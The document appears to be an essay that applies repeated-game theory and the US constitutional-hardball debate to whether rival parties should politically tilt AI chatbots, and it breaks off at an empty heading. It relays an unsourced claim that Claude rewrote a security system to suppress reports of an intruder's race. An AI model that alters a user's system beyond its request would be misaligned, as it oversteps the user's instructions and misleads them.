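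With only one election, the winner enacts its favourite policy, as voters expected. With repeated elections, sufficiently patient parties can both keep to the same moderate policy, because each knows that one breach would send both back to their favourites for good. Less patient parties can still keep to a partial compromise. But however patient the parties are, they may also keep enacting their favourite policies forever, because neither gains by moderating alone.

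The bargain is attractive because a party's loss grows with the square of its distance from the policy. Put the parties' favourite points at −1 and 1, with neutrality at 0. A party loses 0 under its own policy, 1 under neutrality and 4 under its rival's policy. Compared with neutrality, it gains 1 from its own tilt and loses 3 from its rival's. If losses grew only in proportion to distance, they would be 0, 1 and 2, and the gain and the loss would be equal. Alesina's assumption that people mind each further step away from their views more than the last therefore gives a reason for the premise that a party loses more from a rival's tilt than it gains from its own. A partisan who finds a balanced answer nearly as offensive as a hostile one doesn't fit this assumption and has little to gain from the bargain.

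Voters can also enforce moderation. *Political Compromise*, a set of lecture notes by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2017), describes a case in which one party's favourite policy is further from the median voter's than the other's. Voters keep electing the more extreme party while it governs from the centre, and abandon it permanently if it strays. If the parties' favourite policies are at distances *A* and *B* from the centre, the more extreme party stays moderate when the weight it places on the next term is at least *A*²/(*A* + *B*)². This threshold is 0.44 when *A* = 2 and *B* = 1, and falls to 0.26 when *B* rises to 1.9. A wider gap between the parties makes moderation easier to sustain, because the party in office has more to fear from its opponent. For the result to apply to AI, voters would have to notice a tilted model and care enough to change their votes.

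*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) lets the parties' strength vary. In each period the party in power divides a fixed pie between the two, and political strength then shifts at random, with odds that depend on the current position. Any compromise is tacit and must be self-enforcing. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last came to power. Plausibly, a strong party has to get more to stay in the bargain, and then keeps the larger share as its strength fades. If so, a stable deal over AI models need not be neutral. It might allow a mild tilt towards the stronger side, which the other side tolerates because open conflict would be worse.

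Real parties may fail to reach such bargains. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2002), in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, tested Alesina's model on votes in the US House of Representatives from 1946 to the mid-1990s. They looked at elections so close that chance practically decided the winner. A narrow win improves a party's odds in the next election, so if candidates had been compromising, both parties' later positions should have moved towards the winner's. Lee and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Democrats who had barely won voted as liberally as those who had won by a landslide, and Republicans who had barely won voted as conservatively as those who had won by a landslide.

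The House seemed a favourable place for reputation to work, so the result counts against the bargain version, though less than it first appears. A single representative, with one vote in 435, can offer the other party very little by moderating. A president can offer much more by declining to tilt every federal chatbot.

### A worked example

In each period, one of two rivals controls AI models. It can tilt them in its own favor, gaining *g* while its rival loses *l*, or refrain, in which case both get 0. It keeps control into the next period with probability *q*. A payoff next period is worth *d* times the same payoff now. Suppose that once either side tilts the models, whichever side has control tilts them in every later period.

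If nobody tilts, both sides get 0. Let *V* be what a permanent breakdown is worth to the side in control when it starts, and *W* what it is worth to the other side. The side in control gains *g* at once. In the next period it either still has control or has lost it, so

*V* = *g* + *d*[*qV* + (1 − *q*)*W*].

Its rival loses *l* at once and then faces the same odds from the other position:

*W* = −*l* + *d*[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*V*].

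Adding the two equations gives

*V* + *W* = (*g* − *l*)/(1 − *d*),

and subtracting the second from the first gives

*V* − *W* = (*g* + *l*)/(1 − *d*(2*q* − 1)).

*V* is half the total of these two results. The side in control restrains itself if *V* is no greater than 0, which means that

(*l* − *g*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*l* + *g*)/(1 − *d*(2*q* − 1)).

The left side is what the two parties together lose from a permanent breakdown. The right side is the advantage of being in control when it begins. Multiplying out turns the condition into a shorter one:

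*d*[*qg* + (1 − *q*)*l*] ≥ *g*.

Let *g* be 1, *l* be 2 and *d* be 0.9. The joint loss is then 10. If each side has an even chance of control in the next period, the advantage of going first is 3, so restraint holds easily. If the side in control has a 90% chance of keeping it, the advantage is about 10.7 and restraint fails. Restraint stops holding when that chance rises above 8/9, or about 89%.

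| Chance of keeping control | Value of a permanent breakdown to the side in control | Loss needed per unit of gain for restraint to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | −2.3 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | +7.7 | 12.1 |

When *g* equals *l*, the contest is zero-sum, so the joint loss is 0. The advantage of going first is still positive, and restraint never holds, no matter how patient the parties are or how often control changes hands.

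These numbers favor restraint in a two-party country. If a period is a four-year term, a party with an 8/9 chance of keeping control each time would stay in office for nine terms on average, or 36 years, which few American politicians can expect. A holder doesn't need to be confident that the rival will reciprocate. Suppose the rival either keeps to the bargain or tilts regardless, and the holder can't tell which. Restraint then risks losing the gains from tilting for one spell in office, but it could lead to lasting mutual restraint. At even odds of keeping control, restraint is the better choice if there is at least a 34% chance that the rival will reciprocate. The one-clause example was much more demanding because it counted only one term for each side.

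Impatience is the greater danger. At even odds, restraint requires *d* to be at least 2/3. The threshold is the same for accepting a binding neutral rule that starts today, because under the threat of endless retaliation the holder faces the same choice between permanent neutrality and permanent tilting. An official who values each year 10% less than the one before values the next four-year term at only 0.66 of this one, slightly below the threshold. A president in a final term may care even less. However, parties outlive their leaders, and Lee and colleagues cite a model by Alesina and Spear in which a long-lived party can maintain a partial compromise through a succession of short-lived politicians. This helps only if the party has some influence over the president it put in office.

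### Secure incumbents and lasting tilts

The finding that secure incumbents break the bargain doesn't depend on the invented numbers. In *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009) modelled groups that take turns dividing what an economy produces. They found that fully efficient arrangements were easier to sustain when power changed hands more often. Acemoglu explains in his lecture that this is because a group that will probably be out of power next period is easy to punish for taking too much. The result contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group governs better because it can take the long view.

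A secure party may still stop short of the most extreme tilt. In the squared-distance version, with favourite points at −1 and 1 and *d* at 0.9, both sides can sustain full neutrality if the chance of keeping control is no higher than about 94%. At 99% they can't, but each would still have reason to stop about 70% of the way from neutrality to its favourite point. Going further would gain it little and expose it to a much worse tilt if it lost control.

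Laws that limit how far the party in office can go may weaken these incentives. *The dynamics of political compromise* reports that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain the use of power, can produce less compromise. Something similar could happen with AI. A law that forbade only the worst tilts might reduce a party's loss during a rival's turn from 2 to 1.1 while leaving the gain from its own turn at 1. At even odds the bargain needs a loss of at least 1.22, so it would collapse, and constant but milder tilting would replace neutrality.

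Frequent turnover can also undermine compromise if the party in office can limit what its successor can do. *The Limits of Political Compromise* (Cunha and Ornelas, 2017) studies parties that are tempted to overspend in office but may hold back if they expect later governments to do the same. Compromise held under high turnover when public debt was strictly limited, but with unlimited borrowing it held only when turnover was low, because a party unlikely to return to office would spend what it could and leave the debt to later governments.

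A political slant trained deep into a model resembles government debt, because the government that put it there keeps benefiting after losing power and its successor has less room to retaliate. The bargain version of the argument therefore favours keeping political adjustments where a successor can easily undo them, such as in the system prompt.

### How hard to hit back

Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat available, and in theory no other strategy can sustain cooperation under worse conditions. But it did poorly in Axelrod's tournaments, where people submitted computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program that retaliated forever came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it ranked lowest of the 39 programs that never defected first. Other programs sometimes defected to test its response, and it then defected for the rest of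 the game. It was also handicapped because it couldn't announce its threat beforehand, which political parties can do.

Milder retaliation works equally well in the example. Suppose the wronged side tilts throughout its next spell in office and then returns to restraint, and the offender accepts that this settles the matter. The offender gains *g* in each period of its own spell and later loses *l* in each period of the rival's. On average the two spells are equally long, but the second starts later, which reduces its weight by a factor of *d*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *dq*). The offender is deterred if

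*l* × *d*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *dq*) ≥ *g*.

This rearranges into exactly the condition for permanent retaliation, which repeats the same exchange of one spell for another. If the first exchange isn't worthwhile, the repeats aren't either. At even odds of keeping control, the factor is 0.82, so a tilt worth 1 brings a later penalty worth 1.64. At a 90% chance, the penalty is worth only 0.95, so the offender tilts.

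The difference is in how much the two sides lose after a mistake. At even odds, they lose 1.8 between them from one answering spell, compared with 10 from a permanent breakdown. The loss stays this small only if the offender accepts its punishment. If it treats the punishment as a new offence and replies in kind, every later spell will be tilted. Axelrod noted that between two players of tit for tat, a single mistaken defection can echo indefinitely. A wronged party that foresaw this would do better to let the offence pass, but then its threat to retaliate would deter nobody. The parties therefore need a shared understanding of who offended first and when the punishment is over.

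Axelrod described a "generous" form of tit for tat that lets a certain share of defections go unanswered. At even odds in the example, a party can ignore nearly four tilts in ten and still deter its rival.

### Hidden tilts and accidental bias

A party can tilt an AI model without its rival finding out. The argument so far has assumed that each side knows what the other did, as in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where a defection is obvious by the next round. A government might quietly pressure a developer, or a developer's staff might choose training examples that favour one side. The model's answers would change slightly across millions of private conversations, and no user would see more than a few of them.

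When an incoming administration gains the power to respond to what its predecessor did, it also inherits the contract files and can read any clause its predecessor wrote. It inherits no comparable record of phone calls to executives or of what a company did in training. If rivals respond only to the methods they can easily see, they may push each other towards hidden ones.

The opposite error is to see a deliberate tilt where there was none, since a slant can come from training data that nobody chose for its politics. Gemini's images of Nazis, which resulted from a clumsy attempt at diversity, were neither wholly accidental nor wholly intended. A rival who wants an excuse to retaliate will treat such cases as deliberate.

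Both errors weaken deterrence. Let *s* be the chance that the other side detects a spell of tilting, and *e* the chance that it wrongly accuses a holder that showed restraint. A holder who may suffer retaliation anyway has less reason to behave, so what matters is roughly the gap between the two:

(*s* − *e*) × *l* × *d*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *dq*) ≥ *g*.

At even odds in the example, the gap between the share of real tilts the test catches and the share of honest models it wrongly flags must be at least 0.61. A test that catches 80% of real tilts and wrongly flags 10% of honest models has a gap of 0.70, which is enough. If it wrongly flagged 25%, the gap would fall to 0.55 and the bargain would fail, even though the test would still catch 80% of real tilts. The required gap is larger when the holder is more likely to keep control, and is 0.72 when that chance is 75%.

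False accusations do the most damage when retaliation is permanent. If each term carries a 5% chance of a false accusation, there is a 40% chance that the peace will end within ten terms even if neither side breaks it.

### The developer as a third player

Neither party runs the models, so a government that wants them to favor its side usually needs a company to make the change. The party in power can punish that company now, and the rival party can punish it later if it wins office.

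The delay favours whoever is in office. Suppose the government will penalise a developer for refusing to tilt its model, and the opposition, once in power, will impose an equal penalty for complying. If the government has an even chance of staying in power, the later penalty counts for only 0.82 times as much as the immediate one, so the developer complies. To change the developer's decision, the opposition would have to threaten a penalty about 1.22 times as large, or 2.11 times if the government had a 90% chance of staying in power. Opposition parties can shorten the delay, because they often govern some of the states and their supporters include many of the developer's customers.

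Punishing the developer may also leave the party responsible unpunished. If a new administration cancels the contracts of a company that obeyed the last one, the party that gave the order loses nothing, so the penalty does little to deter it from giving the same order again. Meanwhile, the company learns to anticipate what each new government wants.

A developer can also support the bargain by recording and publishing what officials ask for, or by putting up a bond. Axelrod discussed work by Raub and Weesie on "hostages", valuable things that people hand over to guarantee their good conduct. A hostage makes cheating less tempting and can compensate the victim. Offering one also shows what kind of partner someone is, since an honest partner has less to fear from doing so. A developer might deposit money that it would forfeit if auditors acceptable to both parties found that it had biased a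 model on instructions. Axelrod stressed the difference between hostages that people offer and hostages that others force from them. If the government demanded the bond and chose the auditors, it would gain another way to pressure the developer.

### Credible neutrality

Better detection is one answer to hidden tilts, and another is a process that leaves outsiders less to detect. Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't favour or disfavour anyone (*Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, 2020). By a mechanism he means a set of rules and incentives that turns many people's inputs into a decision, such as an auction or an election. A rule that hides any post flagged by five people passes his test, but a rule that hides any post the moderators judge to be prejudiced against blue-eyed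 people fails it, even if the moderators are perfectly fair.

Everyone must be able to see that a mechanism is fair, and that everyone else can see it too. Being fair isn't enough, because people will abandon a mechanism if they expect others to abandon it. Buterin wants the fairness to be obvious even to a poorly informed observer during a hostile propaganda campaign. Two parties that distrust each other need this, since each has to believe that the other won't call the mechanism unfair after the next election.

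Buterin gives four design rules, some of which fit AI models better than others. The first is to keep specific people and outcomes out of the mechanism. A value specification could require equally careful answers to matching requests from left and right, without defining either side's view on gender or taxes as correct. He also wants most of the information in a result to come from the participants, which suggests letting users choose the perspective they hear.

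The second rule is that the mechanism must have public rules, and anyone must be able to check that it follows them. A company can publish its specification and system prompts, but outsiders can't read a neural network to confirm that its training followed the published text, so they have to judge the model by its answers.

Models do worst on the third rule, simplicity. Buterin warns that a mechanism with fifty interacting settings probably has some combination that produces whatever result its designer wants. A large language model has billions of settings, so no one can verify by inspection that it favours nobody. At most, the procedure around the model could be credibly neutral, for example if it used a short specification and a fixed public test that either party could run for itself.

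The fourth rule is to change the mechanism rarely. Buterin connects this to the veil of ignorance. The designers' knowledge of who will benefit goes out of date, but each revision lets them use current information to favour their friends again. Developers replace their models every few months, but they could leave the specification and the test alone for years and make any changes take effect only after the next election.

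Buterin thinks neutrality is never total, and he warns against refusing to do anything that can't be done neutrally. A mechanism also has to solve the problem it was built for, and a chatbot that declined every political question would be easy to verify as neutral but of little use. Where no credibly neutral mechanism exists yet, he would accept an imperfect one with safeguards, such as an easy way to leave or a time limit after which it ends unless people renew it. A neutrality test for federal chatbots could expire two years into each presidential term unless members of both parties voted to keep it. A party that came to think the test was rigged could then let it expire instead of tilting a model in response.

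## The argument for using the levers while you hold them

A party can accept the game theory of repeated dealings and still refuse to hold back because it doubts that its rival would keep the bargain. It may believe that the rival already tilts AI models in its own favor, or will at the first chance, regardless of what others do. If so, holding back means giving up its own chance to tilt them and getting nothing in return. Conservatives and progressives in the United States can both reason this way about each other, and most of this reasoning comes from an older dispute over courts, elections and Senate rules.

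### Hardball in the Senate

The law professor Mark Tushnet introduced the terms used in that quarrel. *Constitutional Hardball* (Tushnet, 2004) describes moves that politicians can defend under standard constitutional doctrine, sometimes only barely, but that break with understandings both sides had taken for granted. The stakes are extremely high, such as control of the whole national government. He argued that politicians play hardball when they see a chance to change the constitutional order permanently.

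A fight over Senate nominations is an example. The filibuster let a minority of senators block a nominee by refusing to end debate, which took 60 of 100 votes. In the four decades before Barack Obama became president, fewer than one judicial nominee a year faced a formal motion to end debate, according to figures in Fishkin and Pozen's *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018). From 2009 to 2013, as Republicans resisted Obama's choices, more than seven a year did. In November 2013 the Democratic majority decided that a simple majority could end debate on any nominee except one for the Supreme Court. The Senate's standing rules call for a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change. The Democrats avoided that requirement by overruling the chair's reading of the existing rule, which takes only a simple majority.

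Republicans won the Senate a year later. In 2016 they refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, Obama's nominee for a Supreme Court seat. When Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch for the same seat in 2017, the Democrats filibustered, and the Republicans used the 2013 method to end the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees too.

Supporters of restraint will point out that Democrats enjoyed easier confirmations for little more than a year before the advantage passed to their rivals. Opponents will reply that a party willing to keep a Supreme Court seat open for most of a year would have dropped the filibuster in 2017 anyway. In that case, holding back in 2013 would have left judgeships empty for nothing. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what Republicans would have done if Democrats had held back.

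### Forbearance

The best-known case against hardball is *How Democracies Die* (2018), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt. They argue that democracy depends on forbearance, which means that officials avoid acts that are legal but plainly violate the spirit of the law. One of their main examples is the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland's nomination to the Supreme Court. Since 1866, every president who had tried to fill a vacancy on the Court before his successor was elected had been allowed to. They also rejected the advice that Democrats should "fight like Republicans", because they thought it would help authoritarians.

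Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, finds this definition too broad. If all 100 senators agreed that the filibuster served the country badly and voted to abolish it, they might offend the spirit of a chamber designed to curb majorities, but nobody would have reason to fear for democracy. Ingham would have officials avoid acts that are legitimate but not generally recognised as such. When an official commits such an act, some citizens protest and others go along. Each group starts to suspect the other of putting party above the rules, which makes them less able to resist together when somebody commits a real abuse.

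A government that retunes chatbots to remove what it sees as bias would probably start this kind of quarrel, with supporters calling the change a repair and opponents calling it propaganda. If a later official told developers to have their chatbots misstate an election result, many people might mistake the outcry for the usual complaints.

But Ingham doesn't think officials should always hold back, and one of his examples helps the opponents of restraint. In it, a prosecutor has evidence that a candidate tried to intimidate an election official. Charging the candidate will look like persecution to half the country, but dropping the matter may encourage the next candidate to do the same. Ingham calls this the "Democrat's Dilemma", meaning a dilemma for anyone who wants to preserve democracy. An administration that discovered its predecessor had secretly pressured AI developers would face it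 too.

### Does one party play harder?

Fishkin and Pozen, law professors at Texas and Columbia, argue that since the mid-1990s Republicans have played constitutional hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats. Their examples include the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, repeated threats to default on the national debt, and the refusal to consider Garland. They also list Democratic examples, such as the 2013 filibuster change and Obama's decision to defer the deportation of large groups of immigrants without new legislation.

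Fishkin and Pozen attribute the difference partly to what each party believes. A party that distrusts the federal government has less to fear from shutting it down. Many conservative lawyers also think much of modern constitutional law departs from the true Constitution, so they see overturning settled practice as restoring it. Fishkin and Pozen admit that they know of no way to measure hardball numerically, and that their own politics may make them quicker to notice it on the right.

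The law professor David Bernstein disputed the comparison. He argued that a shutdown happens when two sides fail to agree, so blaming one of them is subjective. He counted the Obama administration's nuclear deal with Iran as a major example of Democratic hardball. He also pointed out that Republicans had more opportunities to play hardball. In the period under study, they controlled at least one house of Congress for twelve years under Democratic presidents, while Democrats did so for only three and a half years under Republican presidents. Since congressional leaders use hardball mostly against a president of the other party, this difference alone might produce a gap between the parties.

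Fishkin and Pozen (2019) answered in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* that Bernstein had confused reciprocity with symmetry, because both parties can play hardball without playing equally hard. They would assign blame for a shutdown by asking which side wants to change the budget that both had previously accepted. During the shutdown that began in December 2018, Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government with no new demands, while Trump insisted on $5.7 billion for a border wall.

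That same December, outgoing Republican legislators in Wisconsin and Michigan passed bills to take powers away from newly elected Democratic governors, although Michigan's Republican governor vetoed some of them. Democrats in New Jersey proposed a redistricting plan that many observers considered a partisan grab, but dropped it when leading Democrats attacked it. Each party was in a position to act, so unequal opportunity can't explain the contrast. A few state disputes are weak evidence about national parties, but they suggest watching whether a party's own allies object when it tilts an AI model in its favor.

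The budget test is harder to apply to AI models. The parties have never agreed on how a chatbot should discuss abortion or immigration, so there is no baseline for comparison, and either side can claim to be defending normal practice.

### When restraint only loses

In the one-term calculation for the contract clause, the value of restraint depended on the gap between *a*, the chance that the rival tilts after provocation, and *b*, the chance that it tilts even after restraint. If the rival has an even chance of taking over, its character makes a large difference:

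| Rival | *a* | *b* | How many times the gain the loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier example | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Harder to placate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Almost set on tilting | 0.9 | 0.85 | 40 |
| Aggressive but responsive | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Mild but unresponsive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 |

Opponents of restraint are right about a rival that will almost certainly tilt the model whatever you do. Holding back would then be worthwhile only if the loss from the rival's tilting were forty times the gain from your own, and hardly any plausible loss is that large. But this result depends on how much the rival's conduct changes in response to yours, whereas Fishkin and Pozen's asymmetry concerns how often each party plays hardball. Showing that the other side plays hardball more often therefore doesn't defeat the bargain, because restraint is worthwhile with an aggressive party that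 responds to it but not with a mild one that ignores it.

Fishkin and Pozen considered two accounts of how the parties react to each other. In one, Republicans keep playing hardball because they have never suffered for it, and firmer punishment by Democrats would get them to negotiate. In the other, each act of punishment provokes a worse one, with no obvious end. They think the record of the past generation gives some support to the escalation account, but accept that game theory can't settle which account is right. If they are right, the opponents of restraint have a problem, because a rival that escalates when provoked is responding to what the other side does.

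### The conservative case: correcting a tilt

Conservatives who want to intervene argue that models will not be neutral if the government does nothing. Vice President JD Vance made this argument in a speech about American democracy at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that the creators of almost every powerful model are extremely secular and extremely progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". Without "accountability to the American people", he said, they would build their worldview into every search and every chat.

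Vance also said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. In the reported remarks, he gave no source for this and didn't say what form the accountability should take. He called the danger a threat to free speech. But the First Amendment restrains the government rather than private companies, so a federal order about what chatbots may say would raise the more obvious constitutional problem.

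Others on the right say AI leans left because of the politics of the time when it was developed. In Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), Larry Ward, who runs the technology firm Market Rithm, said that AI "came to life during peak woke" and will stay that way "until it is rooted out". In The Blaze's *Trump's AI vision*, written after Trump's victory in 2024, Brian Chau, who heads the group Alliance for the Future, blamed Biden's AI executive order. He objected to its goals on equity and climate, and linked it to the Gemini pictures of Black Nazis. He also cited research from July 2024 that found models leaned towards the Democratic presidential nominee. Solon, in *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules*, argued that Biden's order would have made AI a "federal hand puppet" for unions, educators and left-wing activists. Now that Trump has reversed it, Solon sees the main danger in states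 such as California and Colorado, and wants federal law to override theirs.

The case is strongest on the question of who gets to decide a model's values. Nobody elected the people who train AI models. If an elected government leaves the models alone, those people's choices stand, and a voter who dislikes them can do little except try another chatbot. Vance's argument requires only that models lean one way and that the lean won't go away by itself. It doesn't depend on a Democratic plot or on instructions from a Democratic official.

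Even a small existing lean can also undermine the repeated bargain. In the earlier example, with even odds of keeping control, a permanent breakdown was worth −3.5 to the party in office. Restraint was worth 0, but only because it left the models neutral. Suppose instead that the models already lean against that party, which lowers its payoff by *m* every term, and that mutual restraint would preserve the lean forever. With each term worth 0.9 times the one before, restraint is then worth −10*m*. This is worse than a breakdown if *m* is above 0.35, which is less than a fifth of the 2 that the party loses in a term when its rival deliberately tilts the models. A party that believes the models have even a fairly mild permanent lean against it therefore has good reason to reject a truce that preserves that lean.

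The same figures support correcting the models only as far as neutral. Stopping there is worth 0 to the party in office, which is better than either the lean or the conflict. Some of the proposed remedies would stop at neutral. Ward suggests giving chatbots a wider variety of sources and viewpoints, and Chau wants the government to publish all the feedback agencies give AI developers.

Chau would also ban several standard tests of bias, including WinoBias, which checks whether a system relies on stereotypes such as assuming that a doctor is a man. This remedy is harder to classify, because he thinks the tests force an artificial balance on models, while a progressive would say they catch mistakes.

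Chau's history has a weakness too. He says Biden's order influenced Google, but he also says that in early 2023 Google published its methods for embedding left-leaning bias. Biden didn't sign the order until that October. If Chau's dates are right, Google's staff began without any push from the White House, which fits Vance's account of the problem better than Chau's.

### The progressive case: answering a tilt

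Progressives can make the same argument with Musk in place of Silicon Valley's liberals. Responding to the speech two days later, Molloy (2026) observed in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

A progressive may conclude from Musk's announced changes to Grok, the Pentagon's adoption of it and Trump's neutrality order that the other side already has a friendly owner, a federal customer and a say over the definition of bias. On this view, if Democrats declined to use state laws, or the next Democratic president's contracts, they would be giving up their influence over AI models while their rivals kept using theirs.

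Liberals have defended that last step most openly in fields other than AI. Jack Balkin of Yale, whom Fishkin and Pozen quote, wrote in 2010 that the right answer to hardball is to play hardball back, "to make the other side come to the bargaining table". In 2017 the political scientist David Faris told Democrats to adopt the Republicans' "scorched-earth philosophy".

On AI, the civil society groups that complained about Grok took a milder course by asking the government only to enforce Trump's own rule. A Democratic president who blacklisted Grok, as in Klein's hypothetical, would come closer to full retaliation, but Klein didn't recommend that.

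Progressives have better evidence of intent than conservatives, because Musk announced what he was doing. Conservatives have a broader complaint, about nearly every leading developer, while Musk controls one chatbot that users can abandon. But training data alone can make a model lean politically, so the politics of a developer's staff are weak evidence that the tilt is deliberate.

### Who started it

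Critics of both cases reply that each side picks a different first offence. In the fight over judges, many Republicans start in 1987, when Senate Democrats defeated Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Democrats can start with the blocking of Obama's nominees, or go back to 1968, when Republicans and conservative southern Democrats filibustered Lyndon Johnson's choice for chief justice. Tushnet noticed that each side typically accuses the other of breaking the understanding first, then argues that no understanding is left to break.

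The history of AI is much shorter, but people already disagree about where it begins. Chau starts with Biden's order. A progressive might start with Musk's changes to Grok and defend the order as ordinary civil rights policy. A conservative could answer that Musk built Grok because the other chatbots were already "woke".

Governments could keep correcting a model back and forth forever even if each one sincerely tried to make it neutral. Suppose political positions lie on a line with the true middle at 0, where the model starts. Conservatives sincerely believe neutrality is at +0.5, and progressives believe it is at −0.5. A conservative government finds the model half a point too far left and moves it to +0.5. The progressive government that follows finds it a full point too far right and moves it to −0.5. If the parties keep alternating in power, every later correction is also a full point,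 twice the size of the first.

An opponent of restraint can fairly object that some readings of a disputed history have better support than others, as Fishkin and Pozen said to Bernstein. But the party deciding whether to retaliate will act on its own reading, even if another has better support. A government that wants to correct a model, rather than just take its turn at setting the model's values, should therefore say in advance where it will stop and choose a test that its opponents could run themselves.

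### Using power to bind both sides

A party in office can also use its power to deny a tactic to every party, including itself. In *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, Pozen (2019) calls such measures "anti-hardball" because they make hardball by either side less likely. Examples include having an independent commission draw electoral districts, and appointing a new Supreme Court justice every two years while limiting active service to eighteen years. Pozen describes them as rules that both parties would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

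Getting such a rule adopted may take hardball. Pozen observed that while Republicans controlled both the presidency and the Senate, they had no reason to change how justices are appointed. If Democrats looked likely to win both and were threatening to add justices, Republicans might accept eighteen-year terms to prevent that. But the threat is weaker if the party making it admits it would prefer the compromise.

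Democrats could try this with AI before the 2028 election. They could say that a Democratic president will apply Trump's contract clause to Grok as strictly as its wording allows, unless Congress first replaces the clause with a rule that neither party controls. Republicans who have just done badly in a midterm might listen. The replacement could include Chau's proposal to publish what agencies tell developers, which would expose secret pressure from either party.

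Solon's plan to override state laws would not count as anti-hardball on its own, because it would remove a power that Democrats hold in several states and leave the federal powers in Republican hands. A law that restricted the federal government and the states equally would be a better candidate.

Pozen concedes that some rules of this kind help one party more than the other. Making it easier to vote would benefit Democrats for a while, so he expected Republicans in Congress to fight it. If models lean left, a neutrality rule would move them to the right, and many progressives would see it as a Republican measure no matter how fairly it was worded.

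### If the asymmetry is real

Restraint can also fail because one party has less to fear from retaliation. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) formally models two parties that can tilt electoral rules within legal limits. These limits determine how bad the outcome can be if mutual restraint ends. When the limits are the same for both parties, each can credibly threaten to punish the other, so both hold back. But deterrence fails when the law gives one party much more room to tilt the rules and exposes it to less punishment.

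A law can favor one party without mentioning parties. Legal tactics such as gerrymandering or strict voter ID rules burden some social groups more than others, and in recent decades those groups have increasingly sorted into one party. In the University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Helmke explains that if cities are easier to gerrymander than the countryside, and Democrats live mostly in cities, Republicans gain an advantage even when both parties want to gerrymander. Helmke and Paine (2022) add in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* that forbearance requires both parties to cooperate, so one party's defection is enough to bring about hardball.

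In the repeated example, a party with even odds of keeping control holds back only if a rival's tilt would harm it at least 1.22 times as much as its own tilt would benefit it. Suppose progressives would lose 2 from a conservative tilt, but conservatives would lose only 1 from a progressive one, because a sympathetic owner would go on offering them a chatbot they like. Progressives would then keep the bargain, but conservatives would break it no matter how well progressives behaved. Vance could make the same argument with the parties reversed, since Democrats have little to fear from a Republican government if developers' staff keep models progressive whoever is president.

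The disadvantaged party is then making a mistake if it holds back in the hope that its rival will do the same. It could try to restore deterrence by threatening to retaliate against a tilt, for instance by targeting the sympathetic owner's government contracts. This is the best argument for hardball because it aims for mutual restraint, but it works only if the rival backs down instead of escalating.

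The argument about endless correction is also somewhat weaker if the rival will tilt the models anyway, because holding back doesn't prevent the next round. It is still a good reason to correct a model only as far as an opponent could accept, since people can mistake their own views for the middle however the rival behaves.

Anti-hardball rules hold up best because, once in force, they don't depend on the rival's goodwill, but they do need enforcement that the rival can't easily remove. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order on the first day, whereas repealing a statute takes Congress, and courts can enforce the statute in the meantime. The party with the advantage has the least reason to agree to such a law, so the other party may have to pass it when it is in power. Helmke and colleagues' work suggests that party would also have to check that a neutrally worded rule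 doesn't mainly burden one side.

Even a party facing a much rougher rival has reason to rule out some tactics. The law professor Jed Shugerman uses "beanball", a baseball term for a pitch aimed at the batter's head, to mean hardball that attacks opponents' ability to take part in democracy. Fishkin and Pozen doubt that anyone can define this category sharply, but agree that disenfranchising opponents is very hard, perhaps impossible, to justify. A chatbot that gave one party's supporters the wrong polling date would be an example of beanball. Voters can remove a government that slants answers about taxes, but not if the slanted answers keep them from voting.

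## The argument that neutrality is the wrong standard

The dispute over hardball is about whether rivals would keep to a neutral rule. Other critics reject the rule itself, whoever holds power. Some believe no model can be neutral, so anyone who promises a neutral one is hiding a choice. Others want models to tell the truth even when it helps one side. If either group is right, rivals have no workable neutral rule to follow, and one of the premises of the reciprocity argument is false.

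### Procedure, aim and effect

A rule has neutrality of procedure if the people who set it can justify it without relying on one side's values. It has neutrality of aim if they don't intend to help either side, and neutrality of effect if it in fact helps neither. The distinction comes from Rawls's *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988). According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls argued that no one could satisfy all three at once. He thought pursuing neutrality of effect was futile, because schools and other institutions influence which views flourish.

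Suppose two parties each have 1,000 supporters in a town, with 900 of the first party's supporters registered to vote and 700 of the second's. A chatbot gives everyone the same correct instructions for registering, and half of the unregistered people then register. The first party gains 50 voters and the second gains 150, although the developer didn't mean to help either. To cancel that 100-voter difference, the developer would have to give the second party's supporters worse instructions, which would be deliberate favouritism.

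The reciprocity argument doesn't require neutrality of effect. A party can accept accurate voting instructions from a rival's chatbot, even if they help the rival this year, because it would want its own chatbot to give them too. Neutrality of aim is harder to rely on, since nobody can see a rival's intentions. Parties that distrust each other therefore depend mostly on procedure, meaning rules they can read and answers they can compare.

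### The missing baseline

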